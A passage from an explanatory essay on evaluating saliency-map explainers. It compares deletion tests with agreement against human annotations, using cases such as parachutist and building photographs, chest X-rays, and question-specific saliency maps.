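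Oliva and Lago-Fernández take the agreement with the human boxes as support for the EPC. The Spearman correlation between the EPC ranking and the box ranking is 0.90 with blur but −0.46 with the constant value. If agreement with people is evidence that the deletion test works, the test can't also independently prove that agreement with people identifies faithful maps.

#### Four photographs

The individual cases are more informative than the averages. Oliva and Lago-Fernández kept only each map's top 1 percent of pixels and recorded the network's confidence in the correct label:

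| Photograph | Integrated Gradients: inside the box | Confidence | Grad-CAM: inside the box | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachutist, blue sky | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Parachutist, grey sky | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Building at sunset | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Dog on grass | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The two maps of the building match the human box equally well, but only the Integrated Gradients map preserves the network's answer. Integrated Gradients selected pixels on the building, while Grad-CAM selected orange sky that happened to lie inside the box. A tighter outline would have lowered Grad-CAM's score. It would not have helped with the dog, where Integrated Gradients highlighted the face, as a person might, but the network stayed more confident with Grad-CAM's pixels, many of which were on grass.

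In the first photograph, either the parachute or the blue sky is enough to produce the network's answer. Keeping only some pixels shows which ones are sufficient for an answer, but the network may have relied on others when given the whole picture. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a similar problem for language models, where faithfulness tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore report both overlap and deletion scores and do not treat either as a substitute for the other.

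### A bad map or a bad network

Saporta and colleagues explain why their chest X-ray scores can't show what went wrong when a map misses the disease. They imagine two networks that both diagnose perfectly, one using the disease itself and the other using something irrelevant in the image. They also imagine two explainers, only one of which correctly shows what a network uses.

| | Faithful explainer | Unfaithful explainer |
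|---|---|---|
| Network uses the disease | Good match | Poor match |
| Network uses something else | Poor match | Poor match |

A saliency map may match human annotations poorly because the network is flawed, the explainer is unfaithful to the network, or both, and the score alone does not show which. The poor match is a useful warning if a faithful explainer has exposed a flawed network, but if only the explainer is at fault, a hospital might reject a good network because of a bad map. Saporta and colleagues conclude that people should not rely on saliency maps to judge whether a network uses the right part of an image.

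A good match can mislead too, since even centre blobs and edge maps, which ignore the network, can score well.

Comparing explainers on a single network holds the network's flaws constant, but the more faithful explainer can still score lower. Suppose a network relies on the disease in 80 of 100 X-rays and on a chest tube in the other 20. A perfectly faithful explainer matches the radiologists' outlines 80 times, while a program that outlines the disease without using the network matches them all 100 times. Researchers can use human marks to rank explainers by faithfulness only to the extent that the network and the annotators use the same evidence, which they have to establish some other way.

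### When agreement with people is the question

Human annotations are still needed to find out whether a model reasons as people do. Das and colleagues studied this in networks that answer questions about pictures, and Huber and colleagues studied it in programs that repair code. In such studies, if the saliency maps are faithful, a low score suggests that the model relies on different parts of the input than people do.

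That condition needs checking for each model, because an explainer can work well on one network and fail on another. In Oliva and Lago-Fernández's experiments on handwritten digits, layer-wise relevance propagation tied for second among six explainers on a network with ReLU activations, but came fifth on a network with sigmoid activations, where the version they used becomes numerically unstable. Someone who used it to compare the two networks with people might mistake the explainer's failure for a difference in reasoning.

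Agreement with people can also be useful in itself. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives the example of someone who uses a language model to learn how to solve a problem and gains little from an explanation they can't follow. A developer looking for faults has the opposite need, and *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that implausible explanations are the really useful ones.

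The danger is treating a plausible explanation as faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome where explanations have legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) objects to making plausibility a goal, because a system designed to convince people has different incentives from the people who want to understand it. This is a strong argument against training explainers to match human annotations, but a weaker one against measuring the match afterwards, as long as nobody reports the result as faithfulness.

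### Deciding first what the map should explain

Some disagreements between maps may arise because the maps answer different questions. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, propose settling the question before choosing a metric. They classify questions in two ways. A question can ask for the evidence for one answer or for what favours it over an alternative, and it can concern a narrow class or a broad group:

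| | Narrow class | Broad group |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for one answer | Why a husky? | Why a dog? |
| Evidence against an alternative | Why a husky and not a shih-tzu? | Why a car and not a truck? |

Some questions are mixed, such as why a picture shows a sports car and not some other kind of car. A map that highlights fur texture may explain well why a picture shows a shih-tzu but poorly why it shows a dog and not a cat.

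Elisha and colleagues adapt existing explainers to these questions. To explain "husky and not shih-tzu", for example, they apply the explainer to the difference between the network's scores for the two breeds. They also introduce four deletion tests. For "car and not truck", they remove from 10 to 90 percent of the pixels, starting with the most highlighted, and measure how much the probabilities of the car classes fall and those of the truck classes rise.

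Integrated Iterated Attributions, an explainer, ranked first on all four tests with every network. On CDROP, an older test for questions about alternatives, it ranked third, behind Score-CAM and Grad-CAM. Elisha and colleagues suggest that CDROP is at fault, partly because the explainer's maps look focused. Three of the four researchers had helped develop that explainer, and doubting a metric because it ranks a favoured explainer third is circular, since the metric is meant to test which explainer is better. Their criticisms of how CDROP is calculated, including its reliance on maps with many zeros, are a better reason to doubt it.

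The same distinction applies to human marks, although they did not collect any. An annotator asked why a picture shows a dog might outline the whole animal, while one asked why it shows a husky rather than a shih-tzu might mark only the eyes and coat pattern. A map that correctly answers the second question would have low recall against the first annotator's marks, and no choice of cut-off would correct the mismatch.
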